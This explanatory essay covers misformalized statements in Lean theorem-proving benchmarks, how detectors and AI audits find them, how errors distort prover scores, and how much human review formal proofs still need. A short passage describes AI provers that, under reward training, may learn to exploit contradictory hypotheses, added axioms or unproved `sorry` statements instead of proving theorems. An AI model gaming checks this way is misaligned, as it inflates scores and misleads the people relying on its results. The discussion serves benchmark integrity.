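The random sample shows how much the detectors miss. Suppose they flag 100 of 500 statements, and experts confirm errors in 60 of those. The experts then read 80 of the other 400 at random and find errors in 8. This suggests that about 40 of the unflagged statements have errors (95% confidence interval: about 21 to 74), so the collection probably has around 100 statements with errors in total.

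In a small collection, every statement can be audited. Browning and colleagues audited all 50 of their *Annals* statements before release, even though people had already formalized and reviewed them by hand. They ran Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again, with a prompt written to search for misformalizations. The models found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations and missing assumptions in 7 of the papers. The team checked these findings and fixed the problems before anyone had published a score.

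### Detectors that can run on everything

Ammanamanchi and colleagues, whose audit appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, wrote twelve detectors as Lean programs. Most of them look for operations that may return a default value. When the program finds a remainder `a % b`, for example, it sets up the goal `b ≠ 0` and tries to prove it from the hypotheses with simple tactics. It reports a finding only if they fail. In these two statements, b is positive:

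```lean
theorem mod_lt₁ (a b : ℕ) (hb : 0 < b) : a % b < b := sorry
theorem mod_lt₂ (a : ℕ) (b : {x : ℕ // 0 < x}) : a % b.val < b.val := sorry
```

The tactics can derive `b ≠ 0` from `hb`, so the first statement raises no warning. In the second, the condition is part of `b`'s type, where the tactics may not find it, which would cause a false alarm.

Other detectors flag variables that a statement never uses and ranges that start at 0. Three others look for more serious faults. One searches for counterexamples, one for added axioms, and one for contradictory hypotheses like those in the CombiBench problem about periodic words.

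The audit covered miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench in 13 released variants, with 10,318 statements in all. The detectors produced 4,833 findings, of which 1,518 concerned division by zero and 796 subtraction of natural numbers. The paper describes 398 findings as mechanically certified, meaning that Lean itself confirms the fault. (One passage says 399, but the rows of the results table add up to 398.)

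Half of the certified findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file is a fault, because a solver can cite it instead of proving anything, but it doesn't show that the problem is misstated. The paper's example is the axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1. This is true, since adding 1 to −a/(1 + a) gives 1/(1 + a), which is positive.

### Why the counts are not error rates

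Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 would give a meaningless number because the 13 variants overlap. Seven are versions of miniF2F, two of which contain the same statements, and one FormalMath variant is a subset of the other. A single statement can also trigger several detectors, and a wrong quantifier may trigger none.

Correcting a benchmark can increase the number of findings. An early Lean 4 version of miniF2F has 79, while the two versions from the most thorough human correction have 181 and 193. A problem from a 1990 American competition suggests one reason. Its Lean version assumed that three denominators were not zero, which the original problem does not say. The correctors removed these assumptions because the theorem holds without them. This brought the statement closer to its source but left three divisions without guards.

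To measure false alarms, Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand. In 13 cases, the detector had missed an existing guard. In the other 42, the guard was missing, which does not always make a statement wrong.

They then used language models to filter out the false alarms. On the labelled set, GPT-5.2 dismissed 10 of the 13 false alarms but also 7 of the 42 real warnings. On all of ProverBench, the same filter cut the warnings from 427 to 277. The paper says the filter kept every known real fault, which is hard to reconcile with the seven real warnings it dismissed in the labelled set. The 427 warnings also seem to come from a different run, because the main table lists only 370 findings for ProverBench.

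Detectors of this kind can't compare a statement with its English source, so the audit also tested models on 92 problems, most with errors that people had already reported. The models judged each problem six times, once for each type of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct, and the run cost $13.71. Gemini Flash without reasoning found 80%, with 28% of its alarms correct, and cost $0.48. The cheaper model is therefore the better choice for a first pass. In a collection with fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

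### Correcting all of miniF2F

The original miniF2F has 488 competition and textbook problems, half for testing and half for validation. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every one by hand. They found that the English and Lean statements disagreed for more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 of the Lean statements. ConsistencyCheck reports that experts found errors in only 16.4% of miniF2F, probably because they used a looser standard or a version with fewer errors.

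Sixteen statements were unprovable. One of them asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 if the cube root of r and its reciprocal add up to 3. The Lean version writes the cube root as `r ^ (1/3)`, with a real exponent. For negative r, Mathlib defines this power as half the cube root of −r, which is positive. That allows a counterexample:

1. Choose t with t + 1/t = 3, for instance t = (3 + √5)/2, and let r = −8t³.
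2. The cube root of −r is 2t, so Lean evaluates `r ^ (1/3)` as t, and the hypothesis holds.
3. But r is negative, so r³ + 1/r³ is negative too and cannot be 5778.

Weakened statements were far more common. In one problem, nonnegative integers A, M and C add up to 12, and the task is to find the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC. The Lean version states only that the expression is at most 112. With 1,000 in place of 112, the statement would still be provable, and the proof would be easier. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 problems as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified.

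They released two corrected versions. In the *simplified* version, the English and Lean statements both give the answer if the original Lean statement did. The *competition* version follows the original contests, so the solver often has to find the answer or choose it from a list.

The audit tested whole pipelines, in which one model translates the English problem into Lean and another proves the result. Lean experts then compared the theorem with the original problem. These are the results on the test half for the best pair of models, Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2:

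| Version of miniF2F | Credit for every accepted proof | No credit for excessively simplified problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Corrected, simplified | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Corrected, competition | 65.6% | 61.5% |

The paper's abstract says that the best accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, but the best pair of translator and prover rose from 49.2% to 69.7%. The 40% seems to belong to another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which rose from 40.2% to 60.2% with the same translator. The models did not change, so the improvement comes from the problem texts. It also depends on the version of those texts, because the 69.7% is for problems that often include the answer.

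Corrections had the opposite effect when provers received the Lean statements directly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved about 179 of the 244 test statements in the original and about 166 in the corrected simplified version. It no longer proved 10 of the excessively simplified problems and 7 of the simplified ones once they had their full difficulty, but it proved 5 that had been unprovable. These three groups account for nearly all of its net loss of 13. Goedel-V2 lost about 19 problems overall but only 2 across these groups, so some of the many other corrections may have made problems harder for it.

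A careful correction can still introduce errors. The paper prints a multiple-choice problem whose answer choices include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the choices in the competition version's Lean statement are 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The mistake is harmless because the correct answer, 2, appears in both lists.

A more serious conflict is that Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that their detectors found three counterexamples in the simplified version, while Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every problem. No statement can have both a proof and a counterexample, so either the two groups used different copies or one of the reports is wrong.

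### How far errors can move a score

An error's effect on a score depends on whether it makes the problem easier, harder or impossible. The post-release audit in *Formal Conjectures*, which found 14 unfaithful statements in a set of 100, shows a very different mixture from miniF2F:

| Kind of error | Effect on the score | miniF2F (488 problems) | *Formal Conjectures* (100 statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
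| Weaker than the source | Can raise it | 169 | 3 |
| Unprovable | Lowers it if a prover could solve the intended problem | 16 | 4 |
| Different, but at least as hard | Can lower it | Not counted separately | 7 |

From the *Formal Conjectures* figures, we can work out how far a prover's reported score could be from its score on corrected statements. We assume that a prover that solved a harder problem than intended would also solve the intended version. The reported score is then at most 3 points too high, which happens if the prover solved all three weaker statements but would fail their corrected versions. It is at most 11 points too low, which happens if the prover failed the other eleven but would solve all of them after correction.

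Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean proved 68 of the 100 statements, so its corrected score would be between 65% and 79%. Leaving out all 14 faulty statements gives a range of 67% to 79%, because the model must have proved between 58 and 68 of the remaining 86.

The true distortion is probably much smaller than these extremes, since at most two of the weaker statements had a trivial shortcut. But the audit reports its count of 14 as a lower bound, and any further errors would widen the range.

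These faults affect comparisons between provers less than each prover's score, because all provers attempt the same statements. For example, the four unprovable statements give no prover an advantage. But AlphaProof Nexus scored 66%, only two points below Claude Opus 5, and each result comes from a single run. Two weakened statements, or luck, could account for that gap.

The 100 statements were a random sample of the collection, excluding open problems. If the auditors found every error in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among all statements that were not open problems is about 8% to 22%. The static detectors' findings can't be used for such an estimate, because the detectors did not sample at random and experts did not judge most of the results.

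In the 20-problem test mentioned at the start, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting the unprovable statements raised the two provers' scores by 15 and 10 percentage points. The gain for a whole benchmark would be far smaller, because most of its problems are provable.

Unprovable statements matter more as provers improve. A prover that solves 20% of a benchmark would probably have failed most of these statements even if they had been formalized correctly, but a perfect prover would have solved them all. Thirteen of the 16 unprovable miniF2F statements are in the test half, so a prover can legitimately solve at most 231 of that copy's 244 test statements, or 94.7%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that provers now routinely score over 99% on miniF2F. If those scores are for the test half, they must come from a corrected version.

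### Scores on different versions

People who find errors in a benchmark often correct them in a *fork*, a separately maintained copy of the project. Later papers may report a score on "miniF2F" without identifying the fork.

Harmonic's fork shows why the name alone isn't enough. It is stricter than the older versions on the 1983 olympiad inequality because it also requires the condition for equality. Another problem defines a ∗ b as aᵇ + bᵃ and requires a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. The older versions include this definition, but Harmonic's is easier because it only requires a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

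Forks can also divide the problems differently. In *Aristotle*, Sid (2024) told the Lean forum about Harmonic's score of 83%, and Jason Rute objected to the company's unusual split between validation and test sets. In *One month in*, Harmonic then announced a score of 90% and released its changes to the benchmark. The Lean statements in this release also circulate with the original split, so a score on "Harmonic's test set" and one on "the miniF2F test set" can cover different problems even when both use Harmonic's Lean statements.

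Google DeepMind evaluates AlphaProof on another fork of miniF2F. According to Reservoir's *MiniF2F*, the fork's maintainers removed all known false statements and strengthened many others to match the English. Reservoir's *minif2f* (2026) lists one version of the fork, built on Lean 4.27.0.

Updates to Lean and Mathlib can change a benchmark's difficulty even if its mathematics stays the same. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that, in a separable metric space, any closed set consists of a perfect set together with at most countably many other points. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so the statement spelled one out. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`, and Mathlib now contains essentially the whole exercise as the Cantor–Bendixson theorem. A prover given the later version can use that theorem directly, but with the original it must first show that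 the two definitions agree.

Whether a proof counts can also depend on the Lean version. Before version 4.20.0, a bug involving the tactic `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that had never passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such "proofs" among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Running every prover on the newest Lean doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prover trained on older code may use names that have since changed. Ospanov and colleagues ran three of their provers on Lean 4.9.0 and another on 4.17.0, so even scores in the same table can come from different versions.

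*Formal Conjectures* gives each version of a problem set a two-part name. In `FC100SolvedSet1@bench-v1-lean4.27.0`, the first part identifies the set of problems, and the second gives the benchmark version and the Lean version. If only the Lean version changes, the statements keep the same text. Old benchmark versions keep their errors so that people can reproduce earlier scores.

The status of problems can also change. After the maintainers froze a set of 100 open problems, they reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen now have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature, but the project had missed this. All 17 stay in the set, so a model tested later on these "open problems" may have seen solutions to some of them.

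Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend that new releases ban axioms from problem files and publish unsolved statements with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`. Once Lean has accepted a theorem with `sorry`, later code can use it as if it were proved, so a prover could cite the problem it was supposed to solve. Lean checks that a `proof_wanted` statement is well-formed but does not let later code use it. Anyone who publishes a score should state the fork, its exact version, which division of the problems was used, the Lean version and the number of attempts allowed.

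### Faulty statements in training data

Developers also use formal statements to train provers, where errors usually do less harm because a prover learns from proofs that Lean accepts. If someone translates a problem about integers as one about natural numbers, a proof of the mistranslated statement is still a correct example of a Lean proof. *Formal Conjectures* notes about its own scores that misformalizations affect a statement's fidelity to its source, not its formal validity.

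Suppose a developer trains a prover on 1,000 statements, of which 150 are provable but unfaithful and 50 are false. The 150 unfaithful statements can still provide useful practice. The 50 false ones waste computing time, because the prover never gets a reward for them, but they don't teach it any false mathematics. If the developer used the same statements as a test, the prover could get credit for proving up to 150 wrong theorems, and its highest possible score would be 95%.

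This argument does not apply to every use of training data. A model that learns to translate English into Lean copies its examples, so a mismatched pair teaches it to make the same mistake. A model that learns to judge translations has the same problem if such a pair is labelled correct. Ospanov and colleagues warn that mismatched pairs may reduce accuracy, and note that developers often train on miniF2F's validation half.

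A prover trained with rewards may also learn to look first for contradictory hypotheses or convenient axioms if many of its training statements have them. This would raise its score on a test with the same faults but wouldn't help it prove a correctly stated theorem. Developers should therefore remove vacuous statements and added axioms from training data, partly by using the detectors that take little effort to run, and save most of the expert reading for the test set.

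## How much human checking remains

A machine-checked proof reduces how much a person has to read before believing a theorem. The reduction was very large for the Kepler conjecture, the 1611 claim that no packing of equal balls fills a larger share of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%.

Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit. Full publication took nearly eight years, and the referees never completely certified the proof. Partly out of frustration, Hales started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, mostly in HOL Light. The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years.

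### Seven lines instead of 300 pages

The 1998 proof has about 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of computer code, and the formal proof has about half a million lines. The formal statement, as printed by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, takes five lines, and the definition of a packing takes two more. In ordinary symbols, they are:

```
Kepler conjecture:
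  for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,
  |V ∩ ball(0, r)| ≤ π·r³/√18 + c·r²

V is a packing:
  any two points of V less than 2 apart are the same point
```

V is the set of centres of the balls, each of radius 1. The statement limits how many centres can lie in a spherical container of radius r. It doesn't mention density, so the reader has to make the connection:

1. A ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3. The share of the container that the balls fill is therefore roughly the number of centres divided by r³.
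2. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and c/r tends to 0 as the container grows.
3. Some balls stick out through the container's surface. They all lie in a thin layer around it, whose volume grows only like r², so they make no difference in the limit.

A large c doesn't make the claim trivial, because a packing with a higher density would exceed the main term by an amount that grows like r³, which eventually exceeds any multiple of r². The condition r ≥ 1 is necessary because a tiny container around one centre still holds that centre, while the bound shrinks to 0 as r does.

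The Flyspeck team chose this form to keep the statement simple and to avoid the formal theory of volume. But the displayed text omits the essential fact that space has three dimensions. That fact is part of the type of V, which HOL Light does not display, so the reader has to look up the types even for a statement this short. In the plane, the same text would be trivially true, because a disc of radius r ≥ 1 holds at most 4r² centres, so c = 4 always works.

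Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), gives the sizes of the first three large formalizations of this kind. The last column lists the main notions a reader needs to understand each statement:

| Theorem | Informal proof | Formal proof | Notions in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 43 pages and 2,500 lines of code | 50,000 lines | Maps in the plane, neighbouring regions, colourings |
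| Feit–Thompson theorem | 250 pages | 130,000 lines | Finite groups, odd order, solvability |
| Kepler conjecture | 300 pages and 40,000 lines of code | 500,000 lines | Distance, balls, counting, π |

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture would fill 10,000 pages at 50 lines a page, so it reduces the amount people have to read only because they don't have to read the proof itself.

### What an auditor has to do

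Adams wants an independent expert to audit every large formalization, and thinks the auditor should assume bad faith. Flyspeck outsourced much of its work. Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and paid a cash bounty for each formal proof. Contributors had to prove a statement the project had fixed in advance and could not add axioms. Lean's trusted statement files serve the same purpose.

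The audit has three stages:

1. Rerun the project and find the final theorem.
2. Export the proof as elementary steps and replay them in a second system that the auditor trusts.
3. In the second system, read the display settings, the list of axioms, the final statement, and every definition it depends on.

Computers do most of the work in the first two stages. Adams tried the procedure on the main text of Flyspeck, excluding the three large computer calculations. The original scripts ran in about 3.5 hours, the export took 7 hours, and the replay in HOL Zero took 6 hours.

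Adams used a puzzle to show why an auditor should not rely on reading the proof scripts. He changed an exponent in a trigonometric lemma from 2 to 4, which made the lemma false, and still got HOL Light to accept it. The trick used a function named `eval`, defined elsewhere in the project. That name appears more than 30 times in the scripts with other meanings, so a reader could easily miss the one use that matters. Stage 2 would catch the trick, because the altered script fails when the auditor tries to export the proof.

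In stage 3, Adams found no added axioms and confirmed that the statement and the definition of a packing have the intended meaning. He did not examine several supporting definitions, including those of distance, balls and the size of a set, but the risk is small because these are basic library notions. Adams says that his audit was not independent because he had worked on Flyspeck.

A larger gap is that the theorem proved in HOL Light is conditional. Hales and colleagues explain that it derives the Kepler conjecture from two assumptions, which they established in separate computer runs. The first is a set of nearly a thousand inequalities. The second is that a list of "tame" graphs is complete. These graphs describe how the balls around a central ball could be arranged in a counterexample.

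The project proved the second assumption in Isabelle. Hales reports that people translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, and that HOL Light accepts the translation without proof. He calls this the "weakest link" in the project. If the HOL Light version of "tame" included a graph that the Isabelle version excludes, the HOL Light proof would rely on a claim that nobody has proved. Pollack's rule is that readers must also examine outstanding assumptions, so the seven lines are enough only for a reader who trusts the separate runs and the translation.

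Hales estimates that checking the list in HOL Light might take 3,000 hours of computing. Wiedijk and John Harrison have prepared another translation for this purpose, but someone still has to check that it agrees with the one Hales used.

Programs now do part of the checking that people used to do. *How to review formalized mathematics* (Mathematics and Computation, 2013) describes a review in which the referee had to check the definitions and theorem statements and look for hidden assumptions and unfinished proofs. For Lean, a program called Comparator now detects added axioms and unfinished proofs, but a person still has to check the definitions and statements.

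Timothy Chow (2025) thought the main lesson of Adams's work in *Flyspecking Flyspeck* was that users should be able to export a proof and validate it with separate software. He noted that this check may not be fully independent, because both programs could use the same library for large-number arithmetic.

### When the definitions are the hard part

The Kepler conjecture can be stated using only school geometry, but most research theorems need more. In the AnnalsChallenge project, Browning and colleagues read all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics* published from 2020 to mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections, and rated how hard it would be to state each main result in Lean. At level 1, Mathlib already has every definition the statement needs, while at level 5, supplying the missing ones would be a major research project.

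| Level | Papers | Statements formalized | Of these, proved in Lean by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | – |

Only 40 of the 207 papers, or 19%, needed no new definitions. The share that the team formalized varied widely by field, from 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics to 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations and none of the 16 on Lie groups and related topics. Browning and colleagues say that theorems in subjects such as symplectic geometry and Shimura varieties are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present.

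A machine-checked proof saves the most human checking when a theorem has a simple statement and a long proof. AnnalsChallenge includes several results about finite groups that have elementary statements but rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes more than ten thousand pages. With a Lean proof of one of these results, a reader would have to check only a few lines instead. A theorem like the one in the Liquid Tensor Experiment is at the other extreme, because it depends on several thousand definitions. A machine-checked proof still saves the reader from checking the argument, but understanding the statement may require learning a good part of the theory.

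The team wrote the 50 statements by hand over ten months, while also adding missing definitions to Mathlib. The statements were posted on a public leaderboard on 17 August 2026, and within seven weeks outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them. Writing the statements therefore took more calendar time than obtaining most of the proofs. The comparison is rough, because nobody has recorded how much computing or human help the proofs needed, and the provers may have used the published papers.

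Careful human reviewers also missed many errors. They had experience with Lean and expertise in a range of fields, and they looked specifically for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misread passages. Yet the AI audits later found 11 faulty formalizations, 22% of the set, even though most of the statements were from the two easiest levels. Nine papers had slips in their published statements. The human reviewers caught two of these, and the audits found the other seven. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance.

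The audit instructions included several of the checks that a human reviewer would use: comparing the Lean with the paper, testing special cases of the definitions, and looking for a simple proof or disproof that would reveal a misformalization. Nobody has reported another misformalization since the release. The 40 accepted proofs show that those statements are true, although a true statement can still be weaker than intended.

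### Who reads the statements

Adamczewski and Bloom divided the work on their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, between machines and one expert, Bloom. *Formal Conjectures* already contained 50 of the 68 statements they needed. If it offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that represented it best. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18 statements, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. When a problem posed several questions, he chose the one closest to the problem's spirit, usually the hardest.

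The conditions for this review were unusually good. Bloom curates the Erdős Problems website and knows the problems' history. Each problem also had to be expressible with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. A benchmark on Lie groups would need a different expert and many more definitions.

A person has to review a statement only once, however many provers attempt it. Five AI systems made 340 attempts, and none of the attempts needed a referee. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with the second round of First Proof, where the proofs were in ordinary language. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, which makes roughly 80 to 120 reviews. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system.

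OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results involved fewer people in the formal part. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

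The manuscripts run to 249 pages, but a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read, along with their definitions. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file in the release lists these twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem, its location, and the axioms it uses. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so it records a review by AI agents, not people.

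Quartz (2026) reported that the files contain no `sorry`. This doesn't rule out added axioms or show that the twelve statements match the manuscripts, so it isn't enough to establish Quartz's conclusion that every step is fully verified.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. There seems to be no public account of how anyone reviewed those formal statements. If each manuscript had one main statement and a specialist needed an hour to check it, the reading would take one person about 18 working weeks. That is far less than refereeing the papers would take, but still a lot of expert time, and no single person is likely to know all the fields involved.

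The effort needed to write a formal proof has fallen much faster than the effort needed to read its statement. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook starts from a 2005 rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. The model took 17 hours. Cook concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude, but this compares a person's working hours with the running time of a large computer system. One reader put the computing bill at one or two million dollars, about a tenth of what the human work would have cost by Cook's estimate.

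Another reader commented that the bottleneck moves to whether someone has written down the right thing, but thought that easier proving helps with this too, because people can revise a statement and quickly see what follows from it. AnnalsChallenge gives some support to both points.

### Whether mistakes surface on their own

After the episode with the faulty exponent, Tao argued that errors in intermediate lemmas eventually correct themselves, provided the final theorems have the right formal statements. This is convincing for a project in which every step is formal, because a step that relies on a lemma that is too weak will fail, and a false lemma will never be proved. Such an error mainly wastes time, although it can waste a lot if people build on an unproved lemma for months before anyone tries to prove it.

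The argument does not carry over to a paper that proves one technical lemma in Lean and everything else in ordinary prose. Suppose the printed lemma covers every n ≥ 1, the Lean version covers only n ≥ 2, and the main proof is an induction that starts at n = 1. The Lean file compiles and the paper reads well, but the proof has a gap at n = 1. The referee has to notice the mismatch, because there is no later Lean step that would fail and expose it.

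Chow doubted that an average referee could do this reliably. In the discussion that Rute started, he suggested setting the problem aside for now and working on famous open problems first. Elliot Glazer said that a referee may reasonably not know what to check when a paper relies on Lean for a lemma, and he thought there was probably no better advice yet than to consult a Lean expert. Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

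Rute proposed clear guidance for authors, a well-tested checker, and agreed statement files for open problems. Famous problems benefit most from such files because many people will read them. Glazer thought, for instance, that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had already been thoroughly scrutinized. But nobody is likely to prepare an agreed file for a lemma in a preprint, and its Lean version may have one reader or none. Misformalizations are probably most likely to last in such minor results, particularly if no later formal proof uses them.

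Minor results do sometimes get careful attention. Rute twice saw outsiders to mathematics prove theorems close to his own field. Both proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians refereed them anyway, partly because the theorems were fairly obscure, which made the claims easier to take seriously. Volunteers probably could not do the same for hundreds of machine-written proofs at once.

The results from AnnalsChallenge support Chow's doubt. If experienced formalizers missed mistakes in 11 of 50 statements, a referee with less time and little knowledge of Lean will probably miss more. But the project also suggests that authors could make the referee's job easier by running an AI audit before submission, then sending the referee the findings, a short statement file and some test lemmas. The referee would still have to check that the Lean version is strong enough everywhere the paper uses the lemma,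 which takes mathematical judgement but little knowledge of Lean.

### Significance, novelty and understanding

A faithful statement with a checked proof can still be uninteresting. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. The solutions were often straightforward modifications of known techniques. Other solved problems, such as the unit distance problem, were famous and the subject of many papers. The Lean text doesn't show which kind a problem is. Bloom picked his 68 problems from 652 open ones and calls the choice very personal and subjective. One requirement was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

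It is also hard to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. A problem may be open because nobody tried a small change to an existing method, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts can need time to separate new ideas from repackaged ones. The referees in First Proof assessed correctness, novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations. Comparator does not check the last three, so a journal would still need people to assess them, even for a paper with a complete Lean proof.

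Formalization used to improve people's understanding partly because they had to do the work themselves. Hales divides formalizers into "scribes", who copy the original proof faithfully, and "revisionists", who try to improve it, and he counts himself among the latter. As he revised the text for formalization, one version grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, which made the written proof much shorter but required more computer calculation. Hales rebuilt the argument around it and published the result as a book.

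Seven-letter codes link the book and the formal proof. The code OUIJTWY, for example, marks a trigonometric identity in both, so a reader can find the formal version of a lemma and compare the two. Hales says keeping the book and the proof aligned took considerable effort. The codes are mainly useful to readers who want to learn the proof or borrow a lemma.

Each week, Hales asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the proof he had would help the project more. Until shortly before the end, he always concluded that revising would. A model that formalizes an argument in 17 hours may not produce a clearer version along the way, so someone who wants one may have to write it separately, as Lei and Ren have begun to do for Navier–Stokes.
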